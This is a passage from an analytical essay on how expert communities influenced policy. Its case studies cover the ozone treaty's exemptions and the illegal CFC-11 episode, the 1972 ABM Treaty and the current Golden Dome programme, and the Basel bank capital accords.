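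The exemptions shrank from about 2,400 tonnes worldwide in 2010 to 808 in 2012 and 601 in 2013. The last ones were for 2015, according to an industry notice, *Succes for the replacement of CFCs by HFCs in pharmaceutical aerosols*. Large drug companies supported the experts. IPAC (2012), a group of inhaler manufacturers that included GlaxoSmithKline and AstraZeneca, called the committee's advice "reasonable and sound". IPAC's members had spent two decades developing CFC-free inhalers and had little reason to defend the old ones.

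### Growers against the methyl bromide committee

Methyl bromide had no such supporters. Growers put the gas into the soil before planting to kill fungi and other pests. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40 percent of the world total. Growers of Florida tomatoes and California strawberries used half of the US amount.

The committee that studied methyl bromide was divided from the start. It had 65 members in 1994, including producers who had no alternative to sell. In 1995 most members thought the world could halve production by 2001. In the minority, some thought production could end entirely by then, and others thought it could fall by only a few percent. By 1998 the committee reported alternatives for 95 percent of uses, and governments had agreed that industrial countries would stop in 2005, apart from critical uses.

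The United States asked for nearly 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005. *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance* (Gareau, 2008) draws on observation of the dispute at the treaty's meetings. In July 2003 the committee refused to support the American request for strawberry and tomato fields, citing 232 projects in developing countries, which had found an effective alternative for every use tested except ginseng and fresh dates. American officials replied that soils and climates differ, and that California limited the amount of alternative fumigants growers could use in each township.

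That November, the members could not agree. The American delegate warned that a refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported international cooperation. Gareau calls this a threat to leave the treaty, although the delegate does not make that threat in the words Gareau quotes.

At an extra meeting in Montreal in March 2004, Roger Wasson, president of the California Strawberry Commission, told governments that the state's 600 or so growers could not change so quickly. Jonathan Banks, a co-chair of the committee, then advised them to grant the request, because an industry cannot switch in a single season. A European delegate complained that the process had become "some kind of auction system". The members approved the exemptions but limited new production to 30 percent of each country's 1991 level, about 7,500 tonnes for the United States, and required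 anything more to come from stocks.

Banks had a point about speed, but the growers had known the deadline for seven years. Vanessa Bogenholm, a Californian strawberry grower who had given up methyl bromide, told the delegates that the industry should have run large field trials much earlier, and nobody responded.

Environmental groups did better when they produced evidence of hoarding. David Doniger of the NRDC showed delegates pictures of American stocks of at least 5,700 tonnes, more than the roughly 5,000 tonnes the United States received for 2007. Because of the rule that keeps experts out of policy, the committee considered stocks a matter for governments and did not count them in its recommendations, even though the figure was highly relevant.

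Gareau concludes that the CFC phase-out succeeded largely because it suited the biggest producers and the most powerful governments. Methyl bromide's producers had no substitute to profit from, and American growers feared losing sales to China, which used very little of the gas to grow strawberries. He also blames the looser exemption test, which considered individual growers' losses rather than society's needs. He argues that industry gains influence when experts disagree.

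The evidence supports most of this. It also fits Cross's hypothesis that united experts have more influence, and the signs of division appeared a decade before the 2004 decision, so this explanation does not rely on hindsight. Shoppers did not give up strawberries as some had given up spray cans in 1975, and this low public attention helped the growers more than the experts, as Culpepper would expect.

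But the growers won only a delay. The United States had to apply for exemptions each year, so the committee could keep asking what had changed. American exemptions fell almost every year, and the last one, for 2016, was about 235 tonnes. The treaty still exempts fumigation of traded goods against pests.

### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American oceans and atmosphere agency, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. Production should have ended everywhere by 2010. They had worked out emissions from measurements of the air:

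emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed by sunlight

If sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes in a year but the amount in the air falls by only 30,000, emissions that year must have been 70,000 tonnes. Some emissions come from old foams and refrigerators, but these should decline over time. Instead, emissions in 2014 to 2016 averaged about 13,000 tonnes a year more than in 2002 to 2012, a rise of about 25 percent.

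That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The New York Times also traced the gas to Chinese factories, where it was popular because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to estimate that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year than before 2013, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

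The treaty's members asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate, and China inspected foam companies and closed illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes. Emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their earlier level. Scientists expected the episode to have little effect on the ozone layer because it ended quickly.

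The discovery made international news, but no consumer campaign followed and few politicians outside the treaty had to respond. Experts could act on it because they had measured the air continuously for decades, even when hardly anyone cared about the results. They also relied on campaigners and journalists, who found the factories before scientists had published an estimate for the region, and on the Chinese government, which alone could close them.

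### Kigali: an ozone treaty used for the climate

Companies replaced many CFCs and HCFCs with HFCs, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the treaty in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico made their own proposal a year later. Every attempt up to 2012 failed. That year India, with support from China, Bahrain and Kuwait, objected even to discussing HFCs, arguing that they were outside the treaty's purpose.

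In October 2016, the members finally agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, on the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent by the late 2040s. Industrial countries began cutting in 2019. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, while India and some other hot countries have until 2028 to do so. The 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

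The technical panel had reported on alternatives throughout the deadlock, so its advice cannot by itself explain the agreement. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, and chemical companies such as Honeywell and Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, were now selling patented replacements. This is what Gareau's account of CFCs would predict. The committees probably contributed by making the schedule credible, since delegates already relied on them to say which uses could change and when.

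The public played little part. Newspapers reported the agreement as climate news in the last weeks of an American presidential campaign that had little to do with climate. In Gallup's polls that year, only a few percent of Americans named the environment as the country's most important problem, and far fewer can have been thinking of HFCs. Manufacturers strongly supported the amendment, and the Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

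### The ozone layer in 2026

The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole averaged about 25 million square kilometres at its peak, the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November that scientists attribute its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. Ozone concentrations inside the hole were higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s, so one large hole does not mean that recovery has stopped. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

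Countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of the chemicals that deplete ozone, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. When the treaty's members met in Kigali again in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million to help developing countries over the next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier. They also decided that the expert committees on methyl bromide and foam will normally report only every two years, and that some committees will meet in person less often.

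The experts still find problems that governments are slow to act on. Air measurements show more HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can explain. The treaty's members asked for further analysis and encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily. They also discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries. Without more stations, scientists may detect another illegal source and be unable to locate it. This happened with CFC-11, when they traced some of the extra emissions to eastern China but could not locate the source of much of the rest.

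## Nuclear arms control: strategists and the 1972 missile defence treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which left each of them almost undefended against the other's missiles. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the treaty to an American epistemic community whose theory of how nuclear wars start spread to Washington and then to Moscow. Unlike ozone scientists, who could measure the air, these experts could not check their forecasts, because no two countries have ever fought a nuclear war. Adler thinks this lack of experience helped the experts, because leaders had to form some expectation of nuclear war and models that looked scientific gave them one.

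### Why a defence could make war more likely

Most people would assume that a shield against missiles makes a country safer. The strategists reached the opposite conclusion in four steps.

1. No country can be sure of stopping a large nuclear attack, so it has to deter one by threatening to retaliate.
2. The threat is believable only if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack.
3. When both countries have weapons that would survive, neither gains by striking first, and neither has to hurry in a crisis.
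4. If one country defends its cities, it weakens the other's retaliation. The other will then build more missiles, or may be tempted in a crisis to fire before it loses the ones it has.

Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. If neither had missile defences, the victim could still fire its remaining 100 warheads at the attacker's cities, so striking first would be suicidal. Now suppose A builds 200 interceptors, each with an even chance of stopping a warhead.

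| | Warheads B fires | How A uses its interceptors | Stopped, on average | Reach A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B strikes first | 1,000 | one at each of 200 warheads | 100 | 900 |
| B retaliates after A's attack | 100 | two at each warhead | 75 | 25 |

When A fires two interceptors at a warhead, the warhead gets through only if both miss, which has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent chance of happening. The interceptors therefore stop a tenth of B's first strike but three-quarters of its retaliation, so they are much more useful to A if A attacks first. B's leaders know this, so they have a reason to fire early in a crisis, and A's leaders know that they do.

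In calmer times, B could put another 100 warheads on submarines, where a surprise attack can't reach them. It would then have 200 left to retaliate with. The interceptors would stop 100 of these, and the other 100 would reach A, the same number as before A built any defence.

The danger is less exact than the arithmetic makes it look. Twenty-five warheads would still destroy A's largest cities, and few leaders would start a war on those terms. Interceptors might also stop a missile launched by accident, or an attack by a country with only a few missiles. Even under the theory, interceptors that protect missile silos should make both sides less nervous, because they make retaliation more certain.

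### Strategists in Washington

The community formed in the 1950s. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues found that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy American bombers at their overseas bases. Thomas Schelling, an economist at RAND and Harvard, argued that the mere fear of a surprise attack could push each side to strike first. Physicists who had advised President Eisenhower, many of them from Harvard and MIT, knew how hard it was to shoot down a missile. People from these groups spent the summer of 1960 in Massachusetts working out what they called arms control, which aimed to make war less likely even if the number of weapons did not fall.

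The physicists and the RAND strategists could both support stable deterrence, though they disagreed about much else. Many of the physicists wanted a ban on nuclear tests and deep cuts in weapons. Several of the strategists distrusted the Soviet Union and cared more about making American forces hard to destroy.

President Kennedy gave many of the arms control strategists posts in 1961. Jerome Wiesner of MIT became his science adviser, and Carl Kaysen of Harvard joined the National Security Council staff. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, hired analysts from RAND. Congress also created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as a permanent office for the subject. McNamara had not belonged to the strategists' community, so his change of mind is good evidence that he was persuaded. He took missile defence seriously at first, but Pentagon studies in the mid-1960s showed that the Soviet Union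 could overcome a defence for less than it would cost the United States to build one.

Even so, the experts failed to stop missile defence in 1967. In January President Johnson asked his current and former science advisers and the Pentagon's research directors whether to build a defence against a Soviet attack, and they advised against it. In September McNamara nevertheless announced a "thin" system called Sentinel. Its official target was China, which had no missile that could reach the United States. Sentinel was planned to have 480 long-range Spartan interceptors and 192 short-range Sprints (Lang 2015, *SMDC History*). *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter in a 1974 book about scientists in politics, attributes the decision to Johnson's fear that Republicans would accuse him of neglecting defence in the coming election.

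### How the argument reached Moscow

Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with missile defence. They were building a system around Moscow, which Americans called Galosh, and in 1967 the premier, Alexei Kosygin, said publicly that weapons which prevent an attack do not cause an arms race. McNamara argued the opposite to him in person that June but did not persuade him.

American scientists had been making the same case at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs had met as individuals since 1957. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on it at the 1964 meeting in India. A smaller group of Americans and Soviets, which the Harvard chemist Paul Doty helped to organise, also began meeting that year. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, the Americans explained that Galosh, with fewer than 100 interceptors, had given the Pentagon an excuse to develop missiles carrying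 several warheads each, adding thousands of warheads that could strike separate targets. The argument was shrewd because a Soviet official could worry about those warheads without accepting any theory of deterrence.

Some Soviet scientists made the same case at home. In 1967 the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to the leadership in favour of a joint halt to missile defences, but the authorities refused to let him publish his argument. Yet when formal talks began in Helsinki in November 1969, the Soviet delegation was keen to limit defences.

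The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty also banned a defence of the whole national territory and the testing of interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space. The two governments signed a much weaker agreement on offensive weapons the same day, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. Adler's account explains this imbalance well, since two rivals would be unlikely to restrict defences more tightly than warheads unless they thought defences were dangerous.

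It is harder to show what changed Soviet minds. The scientists who went to Pugwash had contacts in government through whom the ideas could have reached the leadership, and the timing fits. But Soviet leaders were also learning that Galosh worked poorly and that the Americans might soon build something better. They could have wanted a treaty for that reason alone.

### The suburbs against Sentinel

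American protests raise a different problem, because the public did not always ignore missile defence. Time's *The ABM* reports that experts had discussed the weapon for years without much public fervour until the Army began choosing sites, some in desirable suburbs. Eight of the first ten areas it announced were near large cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle, and the interceptors carried nuclear warheads. The Spartan interceptor had a range of about 400 miles, so it could have protected those cities from much further away.

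*Stopping Sentinel* gives most of the credit for the opposition to physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. One of them, John Erskine, read about a planned missile site in his local newspaper in October 1968. He and his colleagues prepared for two weeks before contacting reporters. On 15 November Chicagoans saw two-inch headlines about nuclear missiles in the western suburbs. In Westchester, where the Army was considering the town dump as a site, a woman with a petition said, "We'd rather have the dump." At a village meeting there, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people raised their hands against the site. At a later briefing, the physicists handed out maps of the sixty square miles that an accidental explosion would flatten.

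Senator Charles Percy of Illinois was soon receiving 750 to 1,000 letters a week, almost all opposed to the Sentinel missile defence system. In February 1969 Melvin Laird, the new defence secretary, stopped work on it. In March President Nixon moved the sites away from the cities, renamed the system Safeguard and made protecting missile silos its main task.

The physicists had mixed feelings about this success, because most of them worried far more about the arms race than about the risk of an accident, which had alarmed suburban residents. Nixon met the residents' objection by moving the sites but left most of the scientists' objections unanswered.

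National polls suggest that the alarm was intense but not widespread. *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (Graham, 1986) collects 79 polls taken between 1945 and 1985. In July 1969, 69 percent of Americans had heard of the ABM programme, but only 28 percent had an opinion on Nixon's plan: 18 percent were in favour and 10 percent against. The most educated had turned against the plan by then, and Graham thinks scientists had persuaded them that it would not work. Time's *Shelving the Safeguard* nevertheless ranks the debate second only to Vietnam in stirring popular passions in the late 1960s. Both accounts can be right, because a senator notices a thousand angry letters a week even if most voters have no view.

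The Senate approved the first two Safeguard sites in 1969 only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. The National Security Archive notes that influential scientists supplied opponents with arguments. The Armed Services Committee refused four sites meant for defence against China in 1970 and one to defend Washington in 1971. Defence Secretary Laird later told Congress that he had accepted the treaty because, after three and a half years of trying, he did not expect legislators to approve the full system. He had to persuade other hawks to support the treaty, so he had a reason to say he had no choice. Still, his testimony is the best evidence that the protests mattered in 1972, since they had made Congress willing to decide the issue for itself.

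### Cost, technical failure and parity

Cost is a weak explanation for the retreat from the suburbs. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs of Staff compared Sentinel with a plan that put the sites further from cities, and found that the plan would cost 8.7 billion dollars up to 1976 instead of 8.8 billion. Cost became more important later. By January 1971, 40 percent of Americans wanted to spend less on missile defence and 15 percent wanted to spend more. But a government that wants to save money can just stop building, without a treaty that also binds its rival.

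Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, two physicists who had advised the government, explained in *Scientific American* in March 1968 how cheaply an attacker could get past missile interceptors. Their argument seems to conflict with the strategic argument that a defence would frighten the other side, because a defence that doesn't work should not frighten anyone. The usual answer is that military planners assume the worst about an enemy's system, as the Pentagon had done with the Soviet Galosh system. A treaty also protects each side against the chance that the other's system will improve.

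Soviet parity explains the timing better than either. In the mid-1960s the United States had far more long-range missiles, so a freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind. By 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in land-based missiles, and the two countries could sign as equals. Parity made a bargain possible but did not determine its terms. Nixon's officials also told senators that Safeguard was a bargaining chip, and in 1970 a White House aide won over wavering senators with a telegram from the chief American negotiator, who said that the talks depended on expanding Safeguard. If the threat of an American system brought the Soviets to agree, the people who wanted to build one also helped bring about the treaty.

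The split among the experts is a problem for Cross's idea that united communities have more influence. Wohlstetter campaigned for Safeguard in 1969 and Wiesner against it, yet three years later the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. The experts' earlier agreement had given officials a way to think about the subject, and most of the divided experts still argued in terms of deterrence.

### When presidents chose other advisers

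The community soon lost some of its access. Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, after several scientists connected with it had publicly opposed him. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, had encouraged Reagan. Few of the experts behind the treaty knew of the announcement in advance.

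The experts still had allies in Congress. In 1985 the administration adopted a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed it to test weapons in space, but Congress would not fund tests that the traditional reading prohibited. This is a good example of institutionalisation, because the treaty gave the experts' view legal force even when the president no longer shared it.

However, the treaty had few voters to defend it. Graham found that about a third of Americans had heard of it in 1985, and a pro-SDI paper in the Reagan Library's files (2024) puts the share at only 17 percent. About three-quarters wrongly believed that the country already had a fairly effective missile defence. Many more, about 70 percent, had heard of SDI, but Graham found that no more than a quarter followed the debate closely. In January 1985 almost half of those surveyed had heard little or nothing about SDI,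 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Unenthusiastic About 'Star Wars' Project* (1985).

President George W. Bush could therefore leave the treaty with little political damage. His defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had chaired a commission in 1998 which warned that North Korea or Iran could build a long-range missile within about five years. Bush gave notice in December 2001 and the treaty ended in June 2002. New advisers were not the only reason for the withdrawal. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and the theory was less useful against a country with a handful of missiles.

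Supporters of the treaty had predicted that its end would start an arms race, but for some years it did not. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) lists two further agreements to cut American and Russian weapons, which took effect in 2003 and 2011. Russia suspended the second, New START, in 2023, and it expired in February 2026. President Vladimir Putin blamed the suspension on Western support for Ukraine, but in 2018 he had presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences. These events are a weak test of the supporters' prediction, because the United States had only 44 interceptors for defending its own territory.

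### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered plans for a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. That May he said it would cost 175 billion dollars and be operational before the end of his term, the American Institute of Physics reported.

A year later the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at 1.2 trillion dollars over 20 years. More than 60 percent of this would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Each target would require 780 interceptors because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If the ratio held, an enemy who launched ten more missiles at the same time could force the United States to buy another 7,800.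 The budget office also expected an all-out attack to get through, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026).

The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon refused the budget office's requests for briefings. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says that outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of the design, and puts the cost at 185 billion dollars over ten years. But he acknowledged in April that interceptors in space might be too expensive, according to Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much for Golden Dome's 12-figure spending* (2026). In September he described a more modest first stage, in which the Pentagon would link existing systems by 2028 to guard against an attack by a small state or a surprise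 strike on the country's leaders. Newer technology would follow by 2035.

Money is now the main obstacle to Golden Dome. In November 2026 Senate appropriators cut a 17 billion dollar request for the system, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. The Republican-led committee complained that the White House was relying on a separate budget bill to pay for the system, which the committee thought threatened the programme's success. The White House then asked Congress to allow 5 billion dollars more under a stopgap budget, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026). The dispute is about how to pay for the system, and McNamara's worry that a defence would provoke more missiles seems to play little part in it.

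## Bank capital rules: what happens when only experts and industry are watching

The nuclear strategists had to persuade a president, and later presidents could ignore them. Experts on bank capital are in a stronger position because they include the central bankers and supervisors who write the rules. Few voters have heard of these rules, which help determine whether a bank survives a recession. If expertise and access were enough to produce good policy on a neglected issue, we would expect bank regulation to be one of the best examples.

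### What bank capital does

A bank's capital is roughly the money that belongs to its shareholders, as opposed to what it has borrowed from depositors and others. Suppose a bank lends 100, of which 92 came from depositors and 8 from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the shareholders lose 5 and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay 10, the shareholders lose all 8 and the bank can no longer repay its depositors in full.

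Bankers usually want to hold less capital than regulators would like, because less capital means a higher return for shareholders. If shareholders put in 8 of the money behind a bank's loans and the loans earn a profit of 1, they make 12.5 percent. If they put in only 4 and the bank borrowed the other 4, they would make nearly 25 percent. Governments also insure deposits and tend to rescue large banks. Thomas Oatley, in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, explains that this safety net encourages risky lending at high interest, because the bank keeps the gains while society pays for the failures. A capital requirement makes shareholders bear more of the losses.

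The Basel Accord of 1988 was the first international standard of this kind. It required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, after adjusting each asset for risk:

required capital = amount × risk weight × 8%

| 100 lent to | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| the government of a rich country | 0% | 0 |
| a bank in a rich country | 20% | 1.6 |
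| home buyers, as mortgages | 50% | 4 |
| companies | 100% | 8 |

A bank with 100 in each row would need 13.6 in capital for 400 in assets, or 3.4 percent. Only a quarter of the required capital had to be of the best kind, mainly common shares and retained profits.

### The committee in Basel

The accord came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central banks and supervisors from about a dozen rich countries had set up in 1974. Its members were already officials, so they did not need others to give them access to policymaking. Ranjit Lall reports in *From failure to failure* (2012) that around 2000 the committee met four times a year in private and kept no public record of who attended, what they discussed or which outsiders they consulted. Most members came from independent agencies, so they did not have to worry about elections.

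The committee can't order banks to follow its standards, so each country has to put them into its own rules. Although the accord had no enforcement mechanism, as Bryce Quillin points out, more than 100 countries had adopted it by the late 1990s. Governments adopted it because they wanted foreign banks and investors to trust their countries' banks. For example, three days after economic sanctions on Iran ended in January 2016, its central bank governor promised to adopt the latest standards, according to Jones (2020) in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*.

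### Who wanted the 1988 accord

In the early 1980s, several Latin American governments could not repay their debts. The nine largest American banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil an amount equal to 140 percent of the banks' capital, so a complete loss on those loans would have bankrupted the banks. Central bankers feared that the failure of one large bank could spread through the international payments system.

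Ethan Kapstein (1992), in *Between power and purpose*, examined how this worry led to a common rule. His article appeared in the same journal issue as Haas's *Introduction*, but he did not claim that the central bankers were an epistemic community. They agreed on the danger but not at first on a policy to reduce it, so they lacked the shared policy aim in Haas's definition. Kapstein attributed the accord to both the shared purpose and the political power of the United States and Britain.

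The two countries announced a joint capital standard in January 1987. New York and London were the most important centres of international banking, and foreign banks might have to meet the standard to do business there. The other governments on the committee could help write a common rule or risk having to accept the Anglo-American one. They had a draft by December 1987 and approved the final accord the following July.

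Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, agree that American market power forced the agreement, but think its purpose was to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. In their account, the International Monetary Fund needed $8.4 billion from the United States to help the debtor countries, and legislators demanded stricter capital rules for American banks in return. The banks objected that Japanese competitors, which held less capital, would take their business. Congress then linked higher requirements at home to an international agreement, so that foreign banks would bear the cost too.

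Redistribution explains why the rule was international. Fear of bank failures can't explain that, because the United States could have made its own banks safer without Japan's consent. But redistribution explains less about what the rule contained. The Federal Reserve had proposed a risk-adjusted capital measure in January 1986, a year before the deal with Britain, which suggests that supervisors wanted one for their own reasons. The final accord also let banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. This concession mostly helped Japanese banks, whose shareholdings had soared in value, so it is hard to reconcile with an aim of taking money from them.

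The economist Charles Goodhart combines the two accounts in *Architects of Stability?*, and his version fits the evidence better than either one alone. He argues that regulators had their own reasons to raise capital requirements, but that banks would not accept the increase without protection from foreign competitors. If he is right, the experts chose the method, while Congress and the banks determined that other countries had to adopt it.

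Public concern played a small, indirect part. The request for International Monetary Fund money had been controversial because it looked like a bank rescue, so legislators had a reason to ask for something in return. By the time supervisors argued about risk weights four years later, few people outside banking were following the debate.

### Culpepper's theory of quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper developed his theory from a different technical subject, the rules on hostile takeovers, in which an investor buys a company against its managers' wishes. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he compared France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He found that some made takeovers easier and others kept them difficult, but in all four the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often against substantial political opposition.

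Culpepper argues that a minister who spends months mastering takeover law will win few votes, and that one who defies the managers starts a fight for almost no electoral reward. In *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay* (2012), a chapter of the book, he notes that parties of the left and right readily switched sides on such questions. In his account, legislators and journalists therefore defer to managers, who understand the subject and have time to explain it. Governments often go further and let a committee of insiders draft the rules.

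A former chief executive chaired the Dutch government's Peters Committee of 1997, according to *Quiet politics* (2011), Understanding Society's review of Culpepper's book. Companies, pension funds and the stock exchange had seats, but trade unions did not. The committee made forty voluntary recommendations, which Dutch companies largely ignored. Scholars of corporate finance treat this as a failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper thinks the managers succeeded because they kept their defences against takeovers.

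When voters start paying attention, business loses much of this advantage. Executive pay is Culpepper's main example. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, people in Switzerland learned how much its managers had earned. Campaigners gathered the 100,000 signatures needed for a referendum on pay, and 67.9 percent of voters supported them in 2013 despite opposition from business (Morgan and Ibsen 2021, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*). In the United States, Mark Smith studied more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. According to American Affairs, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

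But business sometimes wins public arguments. Morgan and Ibsen cite research by Keller on German banks, which campaigned publicly against European capital requirements. The banks persuaded other companies and trade unions that the rules would reduce lending to small firms, and the European Union loosened them. Public attention seems to hurt business most when it can't find sympathetic allies.

Culpepper's mechanism is very close to the one Haas describes, because in both, officials lack knowledge and turn to people who have it. They differ in whether those people have an interest in the result. Atmospheric scientists did not sell CFCs and could measure ozone without a chemical company's help, whereas the banks themselves held much of the knowledge about how banks measure risk.

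### How large banks got to use their own models

By the late 1990s the 1988 rules needed revision. They required as much capital for a loan to a very safe company as for a loan to an indebted start-up. The start-up paid higher interest, so banks had a reason to prefer it. Banks could also bundle their safest loans into securities and sell them, which reduced their required capital while leaving the riskier loans on their books. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that these securities were worth more than a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest American banks.

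The committee began its review in 1998, aiming to maintain the overall level of capital, make competition between banks more equal, and cover more kinds of risk. It published the resulting rules, Basel II, in 2004. Lall's comparison of the drafts with the lobbyists' requests shows how much the rules changed during the review.

| Subject | Committee's early proposal | What the industry's lobbies wanted | Basel II |
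|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | risk weights based on outside credit ratings | large banks' own estimates | own estimates for banks that qualify |
| Credit derivatives (contracts that insure against default) | an extra capital charge | no charge | no charge |
| Top-rated securities backed by loans | 20 percent risk weight | lower weights | 7 percent for banks using their own estimates |

The last row made a large difference to required capital. Under the 1988 rules, a bank that kept 100 in mortgages needed 4 in capital. Under Basel II, a bank that used its own estimates and bought 100 in top-rated mortgage-backed securities would need 100 × 7% × 8% = 0.56, so a 1 percent loss on the securities would exceed that capital.

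Letting a bank estimate the risk of its own loans also gave it an incentive to be optimistic, because a lower estimate reduced the capital it had to hold. Trial calculations in the United States showed that minimum requirements would fall by an average of 15.5 percent at banks using the new method. International calculations in 2006 showed falls of up to 26.7 percent for such banks and a rise of 1.7 percent for banks using the standard method. The committee had therefore missed its first two aims.

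Lall attributes this to the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for large American and European banks. The committee's longest-serving chairman had helped found the IIF, and the IIF's managing director was a close friend of William McDonough, who chaired the committee for most of the Basel II talks. Before negotiations began, the IIF set up a group to advise on the new rules.

The order of events is better evidence of influence than friendships are. The IIF asked for recognition of banks' own models in November 1997. The following September, Bank of England economists reported "significant hurdles" to using banks' internal ratings, and two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks' systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The committee's first draft gave the idea only a few paragraphs. The IIF kept pressing, and by Lall's account, every committee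 member had come to support the idea by mid-2000.

When the second draft came out in 2001, smaller banks learned what had happened. An executive at an American community bank association told Lall that by then the modelling approach was "already set in stone". The central banks of India and China objected too. When five large developing countries complained at a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to derail the process.

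Lall concludes that those who arrive first have a decisive advantage when no legislature can effectively reject the result. Regulators and large banks had already spent heavily on the new approach, so abandoning it became more expensive each year. This explains well why the late objections failed. His claim about mid-2000 may be too simple, since Oatley, writing during the talks, described American and European governments as still fighting over banks' internal ratings.

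American power is a weaker explanation. Duncan Wood, a political scientist, argued that the committee mostly served the United States and its banks. But Basel II favoured large banks wherever they were based. It put many American regional banks at a disadvantage, and Congress criticised American regulators for this.

### Best practice or captured minds

Goodhart disputes that the banks captured their regulators. He accepts that the rules favoured large international banks but thinks this happened because the committee was looking for best practice, and the largest banks had the most advanced methods. If he is right, Basel II was an ordinary case of officials learning from experts.

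Griffith-Jones and Persaud (2003), in *The Political Economy of Basle II*, describe nearly the same process as "a capture of minds". Bankers know more than their supervisors, who come to believe sincerely that the bankers are right. Nobody needs to offer them a bribe or a job. The supervisors' sincerity therefore doesn't rule out excessive influence. Griffith-Jones and Persaud suggest checking whether the rules address actual market failures, and treating a large mismatch as a sign of such influence.

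In the mid-1990s the committee accepted banks' use of "value at risk" models, after first proposing a standard formula. These models estimate the most a bank should expect to lose on its trading in a day. With a 99 percent model, losses should exceed the estimate on only one day in a hundred, or less than once in a quarter of about 63 trading days. When Russia defaulted in 1998, the American bank Bankers Trust had losses above its estimate on five days in one quarter. The International Monetary Fund criticised the models that December for paying too little attention to extreme events. According to Lall, nobody on the committee questioned their continued use the next year.

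Experts who applied their own tests of validity should have reopened the question. They did not, which supports Griffith-Jones and Persaud over Goodhart, at least for trading risk. A former committee member later told Lall that the industry had convinced them that credit derivatives needed less capital, and added that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 showed how misleading the risk weights could be. Lall cites the economist Martin Hellwig, who found that some large banks had reported capital of 10 percent of risk-weighted assets when their equity was only 2 percent of total assets. A bank with $100 in assets and an average risk weight of 20 percent counted only $20 of them, so $2 of equity came to 10 percent. A loss of slightly more than 2 percent of its total assets would have left it insolvent. World Politics Review's *Regulating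 Finance* likewise concludes that the crisis revealed the limits of relying on banks' own models and data.

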